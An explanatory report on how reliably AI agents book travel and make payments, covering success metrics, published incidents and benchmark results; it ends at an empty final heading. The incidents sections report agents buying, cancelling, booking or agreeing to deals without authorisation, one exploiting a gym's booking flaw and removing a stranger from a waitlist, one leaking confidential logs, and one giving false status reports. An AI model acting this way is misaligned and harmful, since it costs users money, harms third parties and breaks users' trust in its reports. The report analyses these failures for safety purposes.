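# How reliably AI agents carry out long tasks that involve bookings and payments

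## How an agent makes a booking, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a booking service or a payment card. An agent can buy a flight that a chatbot could only recommend. Bhatia (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, where a chatbot helps a person work out how to do something and an agent does it. Travel companies and AI companies now offer agents that search for, book, change and cancel flights, hotels, restaurant tables and event tickets with the user's money. Booking a single flight may take a dozen steps, and booking a holiday with several stops can take sixty or more. A mistake at almost any step can cost the user money.

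*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles what the model reads, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. The model only produces text. When an agent "clicks" a button, the model writes an instruction to click, and the harness carries it out or blocks it, then tells the model what happened. Each step consists of a decision by the model, the action it leads to and the result that comes back.

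Most steps an agent takes change nothing in the outside world. A committing action is a step that does change something there and may cost money to reverse, such as paying, booking or cancelling. Committing actions can be a tiny share of a run. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two had any outside effect, and those two did the damage. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

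### One run, from request to cancellation

A run starts with a request in plain language, such as a trip for two people to three cities for no more than €2,400. The model turns this into a list of things to buy and conditions to meet, and asks the user for any missing details. The harness stores the request, the travellers' names and the permissions the user has granted. It can also store the €2,400 limit as a number that its own code checks. Leaving the limit only as text in the model's input is a much weaker safeguard.

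The agent then searches for flights. The model chooses airports, dates and filters, and the harness sends the queries and trims the results to fit the model's limited input. The model also does most of the comparison, because this involves weighing price against departure times, baggage rules and cancellation terms. No money is at risk yet, but a wrong date entered here will look normal at every later stage.

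Prices in search results go out of date, and they often leave out baggage, local taxes or booking fees. Before paying, the agent needs a fresh quote for the exact seat or room. The model has to check whether the price has changed and whether the trip is still within the spending limit, though a harness can do this in code and probably should. Some sellers also offer a hold, which reserves the seat or room for a short time without payment. A hold that expires automatically at no charge is not a committing action. Holds are useful on a trip with several parts because the agent can hold the flight while it checks that the hotels exist. If a seller offers no hold, the agent goes straight from quote to payment.

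At payment, the model gives the instruction to buy, and the harness then supplies the card details, calls a payment provider, or stops and shows the screen to the user. Agoda, an online travel seller, lists payment processing, fraud checks and inventory confirmation among the jobs its booking engine does behind a single checkout. Any of these can fail after the agent has pressed the button.

The purchase ends with a confirmation message, which should include a booking reference. The model should check the names, dates and total in the message against the original request while the harness saves the reference. A page that is still loading doesn't show whether the purchase succeeded, and an agent that assumes it failed may buy the same thing twice.

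Changes and cancellations may come weeks later, often in a new run that depends on what the harness kept from the old one. Cancelling is itself a committing action, since refund deadlines pass and replacement seats cost more. The harness can rewind the agent's own record to an earlier point, but Wang and colleagues point out that this does not undo committed effects in outside services. An airline booking, for example, would remain in place.

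In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter describes a short test from October 2025 of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. The reporter searched for flights in Comet, then asked the agent to buy one on Southwest Airlines' website, where the reporter was already logged in. The agent selected the flight and fare class, filled in the personal details, paused for approval as the reporter had asked, and paid with the card on file in the reporter's loyalty account. Southwest's confirmation email arrived moments later. This was about the easiest case for an agent, because it involved only one purchase and a person watched the screen throughout.

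### Websites and direct connections

The Southwest purchase used a website built for people. In this method, the harness gives the model a picture or text version of the page, and the model responds with clicks and typing. This lets the agent buy from any shop with a website, but it takes many small steps, each of which the agent can get wrong, and sellers can redesign their pages at any time. The agent also has to judge from the page whether the purchase succeeded.

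The other route is a direct connection to the seller's system, usually called an API. The model fills in a structured request with named fields for dates, guests and room type, and the seller's software returns the price, currency, cancellation terms and booking reference as separate fields. One call can replace a dozen clicks. The harness can also check a field far more easily than a picture, so it can easily reject a total of €2,460 in a field called "total price".

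Sellers decide what such a connection allows. Through its *Demand API*, Booking.com lets partners show its content only, offer search and send customers to Booking.com to finish, or offer both search and booking in place. Its connection for AI models is narrower. According to Booking.com's developer page *About Booking.com MCP server* (MCP is a common standard for linking models to tools), the tools documented for partners cover search and discovery, and the integration does not currently include creating an order. An agent using it can therefore find a room but needs another way to pay for it.

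Some products use both methods. Vayo, a travel agent from Booking.com's parent company Booking Holdings, either places the order through a direct link to the supplier's system or operates the supplier's website as a person would, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). Three days later, the same outlet's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026) reported that Vayo mainly uses direct links. One trip may therefore involve both methods, which can fail in different ways, and the chat may not show the user which one the agent used.

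### A three-city trip for €2,400

The later calculations use one invented trip, with illustrative prices and terms. Two people want to visit Vienna, Budapest and Prague, and they give an agent a limit of €2,400, including taxes, baggage and fees. The agent needs 60 steps, six of which are committing actions.

| Committing action | Price | If plans change |
|---|---|---|
| Flights for two, out to Vienna and home from Prague | €640 | Non-refundable |
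| Hotel in Vienna | €420 | Free cancellation until two days before arrival |
| Hotel in Budapest | €390 | Non-refundable |
| Hotel in Prague | €450 | Free cancellation until two days before arrival |
| Trains for two, Vienna to Budapest and Budapest to Prague | €180 | Non-refundable |
| Museum tickets for two in Vienna | €96 | Non-refundable |

The total is €2,176, which leaves €224 for surprises. Of the money spent, €1,306 is gone the moment the agent pays.

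The agent spends the other 54 steps searching, opening pages, comparing, asking for fresh quotes and reading confirmations. It also makes some purchases before the end of the task. The flights, once bought, fix the dates for everything else, so a wrong flight date spoils five further purchases even if each is otherwise correct.

This run took 60 steps, but a more efficient agent might book the same holiday in 40, and one that keeps losing its place on the train company's website might need 100. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, because repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80.

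### Completed, compliant, or stopped in time

Companies and researchers often sum up an agent's performance as a success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Wang and colleagues represent a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is a test of the outcome, I is the set of conditions that must hold, A is the set of actions the user has authorised, and B is a budget of resources. For the Vienna trip, G tests whether all six bookings exist. The conditions in I are that the names are right, the dates fit together and the total is at most €2,400. A contains only the six purchases.

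Task completion means only that G holds at the end. An agent that books everything for €2,520 has completed the task. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belong to A and that the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. The €2,520 trip fails this test. So does a €2,230 trip that includes travel insurance nobody asked for, even though it is under the limit.

Safe termination is a different kind of result, in which the agent stops before finishing but in a way the task allows, for instance by asking the user. Suppose the Budapest hotel has gone up in price and the cheapest alternative would bring the total to €2,460. An agent that stops there and asks the user to choose has not completed the trip, but most people would still call that good work. Stopping is better before the first purchase, when the user has spent nothing. After the agent has booked the flights and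 the Vienna hotel, the user has already committed €1,060 to a trip with no hotel in Budapest. An agent that checks the whole plan before buying any of it is therefore better than one that stops promptly at the first problem.

In 100 imagined runs of this trip, the agent books everything within the rules in 70 and books everything but breaks a rule in 15. It stops and asks the user in 10, and in the remaining 5 it leaves the trip half-booked without telling anyone. The success rate is 85% if only completion matters and 70% if the agent must also follow the rules. It is 80% if success means either booking everything within the rules or stopping properly to ask. All three figures are accurate, but the 85% includes 15 runs in which the user ends up with a purchase they had ruled out.

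The agent's closing message is not enough to show which result occurred. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with the move from chatbots to agents, evaluation has shifted from judging the quality of an answer to checking whether the system reached the intended final state. For a booking, that means checking the seller's records.

Whether a mistake counts as a failure also depends on how far it gets. Wang and colleagues use older terms from dependable computing, in which a fault is a possible cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the user specified. If the model misreads 12 May as 21 May but corrects itself at the quote, it has made an error but not a failure. The misreading becomes a failure if it reaches the airline and leaves the user with two non-refundable tickets for the wrong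 day.

A wrong date usually does less harm in a chatbot's answer than in an agent's booking. The reader can check the answer, ignore it or ask again, and usually loses only a few minutes. Someone who acts on the answer can lose more, but has had a chance to check it first. With the tickets, €640 has already left the account, and the purchase can be undone only if the airline agrees, which may be impossible under the fare rules. The traveller also has to pay for new tickets and may have to change the hotel bookings. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that safety becomes harder once a model's outputs are executable actions with side effects. A 2% error rate that would be a mild nuisance in a chat can be unacceptable when an agent makes payments.

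### What can book and pay in late 2026

Lola, an assistant backed by Booking.com, launched on 29 September 2026. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that it can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. According to Lola's *What members get*, members on both the free and paid tiers can book inside the conversation. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) confirms that the chat shows live prices and availability, and warns that Lola still has the usual limits of agents, including booking errors and inexact confirmations.

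Vayo is a second product from Booking Holdings. Vayo announced a private beta on 14 October, with a planned investment of $100 million (Vayo, 2026), and about a month later announced that it could book every part of a trip (Vayo, 2026). Seyfferth (2026), in *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia*, reported that it books flights, hotels and rental cars itself, including at Booking's rival Expedia. If a supplier refuses third-party bookings, Vayo sends the user to the supplier's site to pay. It also tracks prices after the purchase, and its terms allow the system or a member of staff to ask a supplier for a better rate. The beta is open by invitation in the United States only, and the company plans to open it to the public in the first half of 2027.

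Instinct, from a start-up about a year old, goes furthest in acting for its user. It has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and it operates websites, reads verification codes and uses the user's bank cards to complete purchases, according to an interview with its founder, 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026). At the start of October it still required an invitation code, but it was handling transactions at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. Bhatia gave it a month of errands, such as tracking flight prices and shortlisting hotels, and was surprised at how well it managed most of them, but was also left uneasy. Instinct had access to Bhatia's Gmail, and disconnecting the account does not automatically delete the emails and other data Instinct has already stored. It also sent one email before Bhatia approved the final wording.

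The large AI companies have been more careful about letting agents use payment cards. According to Travel Weekly, in late 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could search for and book flights and other travel, but the user had to take over for sensitive steps such as payment. Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, could complete a purchase with a stored card. Google's Project Mariner was then an experiment for US subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had begun limited tests of hotel booking by agent with users in the United States.

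As of August 2026, AI tools still accounted for less than 1% of room nights booked, 商傳媒 reported.

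## What has happened when agents booked trips, tables and events

AI agents handle only a small share of travel so far, but users have already published a fair number of their results, good and bad. Many of the newest cases involve Instinct, which makes phone calls as well as operating websites. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent*, reported in late September that Instinct had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, and that EU rules have required agents that call businesses to say they are not human since 2 August. Of the three ways to book, which are websites, direct connections and phone calls, phone calls can leave the least evidence to check, since the only proof of a reservation may be what someone said on the call.

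### Bookings that went well

The writer of Fintech Brain Food, a newsletter on financial technology, asked Instinct to book a family Sunday lunch at a local pub, which it did through the pub's awkward web form. When the family needed to move the lunch by a day, the writer sent a voice note, Instinct changed the booking, and a confirmation arrived. Instinct later moved the lunch by 90 minutes after a message that called it only "that thing we did". It found the right booking both times, although the requests gave it very little information.

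Another early user, Sheel Mohnot, had Instinct link two separate United Airlines reservations, book an appointment at the motor-vehicle office and negotiate a Comcast bill down from $100 to $60 within five days. Bhatia had it contact airlines to claim missing points from past flights. Skift (2026), a travel-industry publication, credited Instinct with booking, watching fares and rebooking after a few text messages, but said reliability would be the harder test.

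Even the enthusiastic newsletter writer says that Instinct "still breaks" and sometimes hands the whole job back to the user. Stopping there is safe if the agent hasn't bought anything yet.

Mistakes in most of these tasks would have done little harm. A pub that lets a family move its lunch booking twice for free would probably also have let them correct a wrong date, and watching a fare doesn't commit anyone to buying a ticket. The Southwest ticket that Travel Weekly's reporter bought through Comet is better evidence about payments because it involved a real card payment, although the reporter watched and the agent paused for approval.

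### Acting when the user asked only for information

An Instinct user wrote in a post on X that the agent cancelled a flight when the user wanted to know the cancellation terms. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), the agent allegedly did this while trying to display the terms, before it had shown what cancelling would cost.

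That detail suggests that the likely cause is confusion between two buttons. Many booking sites show the refund only after the customer presses a button marked "cancel", and a second button then confirms the choice. A person presses the first one just to see the refund. An agent that works from a picture of the page has to judge which button it is looking at, and a wrong guess cancels the booking. On the invented trip to Vienna, an agent asked about the fare rules could cancel the flights by mistake, and the travellers could lose the €640 they paid and have to buy new tickets at whatever the price was by then.

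A direct connection makes this slip less likely, because the seller can make reading the terms and cancelling two separate requests. Fintech Brain Food describes a draft standard, WebMCP, that would do something similar for ordinary websites. A site would publish a list of actions, such as changing a booking, and the agent would call one by name instead of guessing which button to click.

A similar failure happened much earlier, in February 2025, when Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31, including fees. OpenAI had designed it to ask for approval before placing an order, but that step did not work.

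The egg and flight incidents happened about a year and a half apart and involved different companies. In both, the agent took a step that the user might have wanted next, since people who ask about cancellation terms are often thinking of cancelling, and people who ask for cheap eggs usually want to buy some. But the user had authorised only a search, so the set A of authorised actions contained no committing action. This type of failure is fairly easy to guard against in principle. If a harness can identify a request as only a question, it can refuse every call that pays, books or cancels, without assessing whether the purchase is a good one. Identifying those requests is harder, because people use "can you find us a table for Friday?" to ask for either a search or a booking.

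### Committing without approval

A man in Los Angeles faced a $200 charge after Instinct booked a restaurant table he had not authorised. Direct Message News calls it a no-show fee in the headline and a cancellation fee in the text. A no-show fee would suggest he learned of the booking too late to do anything about it, in which case a prompt message from the agent might have saved him the money. If it was a cancellation fee, he may have known about the booking and had to pay to cancel it.

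Instinct also sent an email before Bhatia had approved it. Nothing bad came of it, and Bhatia then told Instinct always to ask permission. An instruction like that may exist only as text in the model's input, and the model can lose it, as happened when an agent tried to delete a user's emails in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

In a project by Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, agents organised a party, and one of them placed a £1,426.20 catering order without approval. The Guardian reported that the order failed because the agent had no card. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* adds that the agent later lost its access to email. The missing card was a better safeguard than removing email access, because it prevented payment and did not depend on the model's judgement. The caterer could still have turned away other work before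 the order failed.

Semafor's reporter learned of the catering order from a different agent in the same project. That agent declined to list the other journalists it had approached, saying the list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it handed them over, including the journalists' names and some of their emails. An agent can also fail to apply a rule about money when the spending takes another form. If told not to "buy" anything without asking, it might still accept an offer by email or reserve a table that carries a $200 fee.

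An agent can agree to spend money without having a payment card. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that an agent had agreed to a sponsorship of about $31,000 at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. This was the largest sum in any of these cases. Whether such an agreement binds the user is a legal question, but even if it doesn't, someone has to contact the organisers to back out. The term "committing action" therefore has to cover more than payment, because a harness that monitors only the checkout page will miss an agreement made in a message.

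### When the booking would not go through

Popular restaurants and classes fill up, and some sellers refuse agents altogether. How an agent responds to being turned down can matter more than how well it fills in a form.

Some agents keep trying to book a table after a person would have given up, so the harness has to limit the number of attempts. Resy, a restaurant-booking platform, temporarily suspended a user's account after the agent Instinct flooded the platform with reservation attempts. Business Insider identified the user as a venture capitalist. There was no charge, but a suspension can be a nuisance for some time, and the user may have other tables booked through the account.

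Andrew, who works at an AI company in Australia, wanted a place in a popular morning class at a gym there. He asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to help. His used Anthropic's Claude as its model. Citing Australia's ABC, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent exploited a flaw in the gym's software and booked classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had never asked it to do. That person had been ahead of Andrew in the queue for an earlier class, according to *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026). The agent said it had removed the person to test its capabilities and could not put them back.

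The agent's explanation may not describe what led to the action, since a model's account of its own reasons is itself generated text. The action harmed a stranger who had no say in whether Andrew used an agent. Because no money moved, neither a spending cap nor a confirmation step for purchases would have caught it. The harm was small, since the stranger lost a place in a queue rather than a confirmed booking, but the same behaviour on an airline's standby list would be much worse.

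Sellers have begun to respond to AI agents. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported in November that United Airlines had banned them from booking flights for customers. An agent now breaks United's rules even if it buys the right ticket at the right price with its user's approval. Airlines have reason to be wary because bots have long copied their prices and overloaded their sites, as Fintech Brain Food acknowledges. A site can mistake an agent acting for a paying customer for one of these bots, and the customer then sees only a website that seems broken.

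Agents can also fail by working for too long without booking anything. In June 2025 the AI Village, a public experiment that gives several agents their own computers and a shared goal, had its agents organise an event. They spent weeks looking for a venue, and 23 people eventually met in a park. Nobody lost a deposit, and by a generous test the agents completed the task, but a person could have suggested the park on the first day. The models of mid-2025 were far weaker than today's, so the case is more useful as an example of drift than as a guide to how long the job would take now.

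### Overspending and false reports

Fowler had wanted cheap eggs, so the $31 purchase was overspending as well as unrequested. Agents that exceed a stated holiday budget seldom make the news, probably because the result looks ordinary. A user who set a limit of €2,400 and was charged €2,430 may only grumble, or may not notice because the total is spread across six receipts.

Receipts don't show when an agent overspent because it never saw a better price. Bain's *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* has some evidence on where agents look, though Bain is a consultancy with an interest in persuading airlines to prepare for such bookings. It gave three major language models 60 prompts to book a flight. The test covered three large European airlines and their ten most relevant markets, but none of the prompts named an airline. The models went directly to airline websites only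 about 5% of the time, so a user who assumes the agent has checked the airline's own price will usually be wrong. The fares the models found were not necessarily worse, since other sites can be cheaper.

False reports about what an agent has done are even rarer among these cases. The nearest example is the simulated software company, where the agent kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply from the wrong person. In a real booking, a false report delays discovery of the problem. A user who reads that the hotel in Prague is booked has no reason to complain until the receptionist cannot find the reservation, and by then the cause could be the agent, the hotel or a website in between. The gym agent's report was accurate enough for Andrew to know that a stranger had lost a place.

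### Why publicised incidents give no failure rate

The three Instinct incidents cannot establish Direct Message News's conclusion that such cases are "not edge cases" and are "the product", though it may turn out to be true. The expected number of public incidents is the number of bookings an agent makes, multiplied by the chance that a booking goes badly wrong and the chance that a bad one becomes public. Newspaper readers see only the public incidents, without any of those three numbers.

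Instinct's transactions total more than $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. If the average purchase was $200, which is a guess, that makes roughly 400,000 purchases a month. The table shows what three public incidents in a month would imply at different failure rates.

| Share of purchases that go badly wrong | Bad purchases in a month | Share of those that would become public |
|---|---|---|
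| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | About 1 in 130 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | About 1 in 13 |

Any of the rows could be right, even the top one, because most people who lose $50 on a booking complain to the company or to nobody. The difference matters a great deal to a user choosing an agent. At 1 in 100, a user would probably have a bad purchase within a few dozen holidays like the Vienna trip, which had six purchases, while at 1 in 10,000 most people would never have one.

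The cases also cannot show which type of failure is the most common, because r varies with the type. People are more likely to post about a cancelled flight than about an extra €15 a night for a hotel room, which they may never notice. Five of the cases above involve an agent that booked, bought, sent or agreed to something without permission, and only the eggs involve a bad price, but we can't infer from this that unauthorised purchases are more frequent than bad prices. A company's fame also affects r, since reporters had more reason to write about a $200 restaurant fee once the company behind it was worth billions.

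The success stories are biased too. Fintech Brain Food reports that Instinct quickly became very popular in the venture-capital world, and people who fund or write about start-ups are more likely than most to like a new start-up and say so publicly. They also tend to post when the confirmation arrives, before they can know whether the booking will be honoured.

Tests by journalists avoid part of this problem, because the writer usually decides to publish before knowing the result. But the writer also picks the task, and often chooses an easy or entertaining one. A WIRED reporter, for example, tried agents on a short trip to Bruges, which is not a representative sample of the bookings ordinary people make. One trial is also very little evidence, because an agent that fails half the time could still buy Travel Weekly's Southwest ticket without any problems.

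Calculating a failure rate requires counting every attempt, including the uneventful ones. The companies have most of the data for this in their logs and their records of refunds and complaints.

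## How often agents get travel tasks right in controlled tests

Researchers can count every attempt if they simulate the sellers. In a booking benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, the railway and hotels are computer programs with fixed timetables, rooms and prices. The agent receives tools for searching, booking and cancelling, and a request with stated limits. When the agent stops, a grading program checks the simulated sellers' records for the right bookings. No real money moves, and every agent has the same choices at the same prices.

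Counting the tasks that agents say they finished would greatly overstate their success rate. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 24 invented tasks, some in deliberately harder versions, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agents declared the task finished in 823 runs (76%) but reached the goal in only 307 (28%). In some of the runs that fell short, the agent may have admitted this in its report.

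### A conference trip for 290.00

One of the 24 tasks resembles an ordinary business trip. A traveller is taking the train to a conference that starts at 14:00 and ends at 17:00 two days later. The traveller has already bought the return ticket, but a timetable change has since cut the connection on the way back to four minutes, and the travel rules require at least twelve. The agent must buy the outbound ticket, move the return to a workable train, book two nights in a hotel, and send the traveller an itinerary with the cost. New fares, the hotel and any fare lost by cancelling a non-refundable ticket can total at most 290.00. Moving the disrupted return is free.

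The simulated sellers offer six outbound journeys, six returns and five hotels, and several of these are traps. The cheapest outbound journey has an eight-minute connection, another cheap one arrives too late, and a first-class fare looks like good value but breaks the travel policy. Only two returns are allowed, and only three hotels are both within 1.5 km of the venue and include breakfast. Only three outbound journeys fit the budget once the agent adds a hotel.

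The grader makes three separate checks.

| Check | What the grader requires | A run that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exactly one valid ticket each way and one valid hotel stay, new spending of at most 290.00, and an itinerary sent to the traveller | The agent leaves the disrupted return ticket as it is |
| Process | No first-class ticket at any point, never two tickets for one direction or two hotel stays at once, and no cancelling of the original return | The agent buys the cheap first-class fare, which meets the times and the budget |
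| Report | An itinerary that matches the final bookings, with new spending correct to within 0.01 | The agent books everything correctly but states the wrong total |

The process check matters because an agent can make an expensive mistake that doesn't show in the final bookings. An agent that buys two outbound tickets and cancels one may end up with the right bookings, but on a real railway the traveller could have lost the fare for the cancelled ticket.

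Zhu and colleagues tested the grader with seven scripted wrong solutions, each required to fail a particular check. Their correct solution takes 11 to 13 tool calls, so this task is much shorter than the 60-step trip to Vienna, Budapest and Prague.

### Results by model

All 15 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they are small enough for a powerful laptop or a single graphics card. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the largest commercial models. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 24, in which each model reached the goal. The last column covers runs in which the agent started with one outdated piece of information and received a correction during the task.

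| Model | Developer | Correct information from the start | Correction during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B (coding version) | Qwen | 22 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 22 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Qwen | 17 | 14 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | IBM | 17 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 11 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | NVIDIA | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen | 8 | 4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | IBM | 7 | 4 |
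| Gemma 4 12B | Google | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 3 | 0 |
| LFM2.5 24B | Liquid AI | 1 | 2 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 0 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVIDIA | 0 | 0 |
| LFM2.5 8B | Liquid AI | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 24 tasks involve travel and scheduling. When given correct information from the start, the 15 models succeeded in 13 of 45 runs on these three tasks. They succeeded in three of 15 runs on a two-day sightseeing plan, and in ten of 30 on the conference trip and a meeting across time zones. The two leading models did far better. Each completed 11 of the 12 tasks that require changing a booking, an order, a ledger or a program, so each must have completed at least two of the three travel tasks.

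Across all versions, 276 runs reached the goal and were subject to all three checks. Of these, 265 passed every check, three broke a rule along the way, and eight had a faulty report. The process check means little on its own, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Nemotron 3 Nano got a perfect process score without completing a single task.

### When the traveller changes the trip

In the conference task, the agent first reads that the conference starts a day later than it really does. A notice with the right date arrives with the first search result, usually before the agent has bought anything. Across all tasks and models, 52 of the 129 earlier successes became failures in the version with a correction, while 20 of the 231 earlier failures became successes. Each model ran each version only once, so chance explains some of the changes in both directions. Still, the net loss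 suggests that agents often mishandle even a plainly worded correction.

Real travellers also add conditions, withdraw them and change their minds. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this the main difficulty. A second language model plays the user, and the agent uses 18 tools to plan a trip to two or three cities, without buying anything. The longest conversations have 15 messages from the user, more than 150 tool calls and over 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

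Shen and colleagues grade each plan against a strict standard and a loose one. A plan passes the strict standard if it meets every requirement. It can pass the loose standard with one broken user requirement and up to two flaws in how sensibly the agent arranged the trip, as long as it is feasible. GPT-5.2 scored highest overall with its "thinking" mode on, which makes the model reason at length before it acts.

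| Type of conversation | GPT-5.2 with thinking, loose | GPT-5.2 with thinking, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 49% |
| Medium | 55% | 13% |
| Hard: many small changes over a long conversation | 44% | 14% |
| Hard: impossible demands that the user later withdraws | 18% | 0% |
| Hard: vague wishes that become clear only later | 20% | 0% |
| Hard: switching between two plans or merging them | 36% | 10% |
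| All conversations | 45.0% | 18.5% |

With thinking on for both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with 40.0% on the loose standard and 10.5% on the strict one, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 32.0% and 8.5%. The strict figures matter more for a trip that someone will pay for, because the requirement an agent can miss under the loose standard could be the one the user cares about most.

Agents did better when they received all the requirements in a single message. They scored about 10 percentage points higher on conditions that affect the whole trip, such as opening hours and the order of the sights. On the two hardest sets of conversations, they scored more than 20 points higher under the loose standard. Users can get better results by stating every condition at the start.

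### Acceptable trips and the best one

A trip can meet every condition and still cost far more than necessary. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 281 requests for trips to US national parks, using hotel and flight offers from Booking.com. In each request, the user sets firm limits and states an aim, such as the lowest total cost or as many wish-list items as possible.

Because the offers do not change, a program can find the best trip by listing every combination of hotel, flight and park permit that the request calls for, discarding those that break a limit, and ranking the rest by how well they meet the user's aim. The agent's choice is acceptable if it appears anywhere in this ranking, and near-best if it is in the top 5% or, in a more lenient version, the top 10%.

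One user asks for the cheapest four-day trip from New York to Yosemite for under $1,500. Of the 1,800 acceptable combinations, the cheapest costs $1,160.50. If an agent chose one at $1,480, it would stay within the limit, but the user would pay about $320 more than necessary.

The commercial models found an acceptable trip in 70–90% of cases, but a near-best trip in only about 20–60%. GPT-5 found a trip in the top 5% in a little over half of its conversations, compared with roughly 40% for Claude Opus 4, a third for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a quarter for GPT-4o. The agents fell short mostly because they looked at too few dates and offers. Faulty tool calls were a smaller problem, making up only 1.45% of GPT-5's calls and 0.3% of those by the newer Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write small programs to search more systematically, its rate of finding a trip in the top 10% rose from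 57% to 66%.

Qin and colleagues compared how seven models did with simulated users who trusted the agent and with users who asked it to double-check its answer. The difference was small and statistically insignificant for every model. Asking which dates and hotels the agent has looked at is probably more useful, because rechecking the same short list cannot turn up a cheaper trip. Agents did worse when users took longer to reveal their conditions, which fits the results from TRIP-Bench.

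### Requests that cannot be met

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refuse when they should by making 267 of its 800 travel requests impossible. In 89 of these, the user insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in the cities on the trip. Another 89 require a direct flight that no airline in the database offers, and in the last 89 the budget is below the lowest possible cost. The agent must name the correct reason to get any credit. For example, if a user allowed €1,000 for a three-city trip that would cost at least €1,800, an agent would get full marks for saying the budget is too small but zero for saying only "I can't book this".

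GPT-5.6 gave the right reason for refusing in 97.0% of the impossible requests, but its plans met every requirement in only 46.2% of the possible ones. Kimi-K2.5 was second on the possible requests with 17.1%, and gave the right reason in 93.6% of the impossible ones. The median of the 15 models on possible requests was 6.6%, and none of the plans from Amazon's Nova Pro met every requirement. Weak models were also much worse at refusing. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, gave the right reason in only 23.2% of the impossible requests.

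Qi and colleagues are right to report the two scores separately. Combining them would give GPT-5.6 a success rate of 63%, but that figure would rise if the test contained more impossible requests.

Most of GPT-5.6's failures involve needs that the user implies but does not state, such as suitable facilities for someone travelling with children. It missed these in 53.7% of the tasks where they applied, but met each of the other requirements, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time. The grader uses a fixed list of what each kind of traveller needs, so a real family might be happy with a hotel that fails the check. A user who spells out such needs could expect better results than 46.2%, although the test does not measure how much better.

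The agents in this test submitted one complete plan at the end, so the high refusal score does not show whether an agent that buys as it goes would notice an impossible budget before paying for the flights.

Results conflict on whether extra reasoning helps. In TREK, Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 6.6% on the possible requests, well below Kimi-K2.5, but these are different versions of the model, and other changes could explain the gap. Shen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same model. Under the loose standard, GPT-5.2 scored 13.3% without thinking and 45.0% with it.

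### Progress since 2024

In TravelPlanner, one of two 2024 benchmarks that shaped most of the later ones, an agent searches six travel databases and writes a plan for several days that must satisfy the user's conditions and common sense. An agent built on GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of the time. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reached 44.4% with a Google Cloud system that divides the work between several agents. Some search, one lists the constraints, and another checks the plan and sends it back if it breaks any. The best alternative system in the comparison reached 23.3%. Much stronger models have come out since, so a higher score is probably possible today.

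Choi and colleagues also tested their system with live web search and users who revised their requests. It passed 84% of the time, compared with 27% for a single agent doing all the work. These tasks were different from TravelPlanner's, so the 84% does not show further progress on that benchmark.

The other benchmark, tau-bench, tests the agent as a customer-service worker at an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's policy as it looks up and changes records. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. Qi and colleagues cite a best archived score of 46.0% for the airline tasks and 69.2% for the shop tasks, without naming the model. The airline tasks are more like real booking than writing a plan is, because the agent can make a wrong change to a reservation that stays in the records.

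### Getting it right every time

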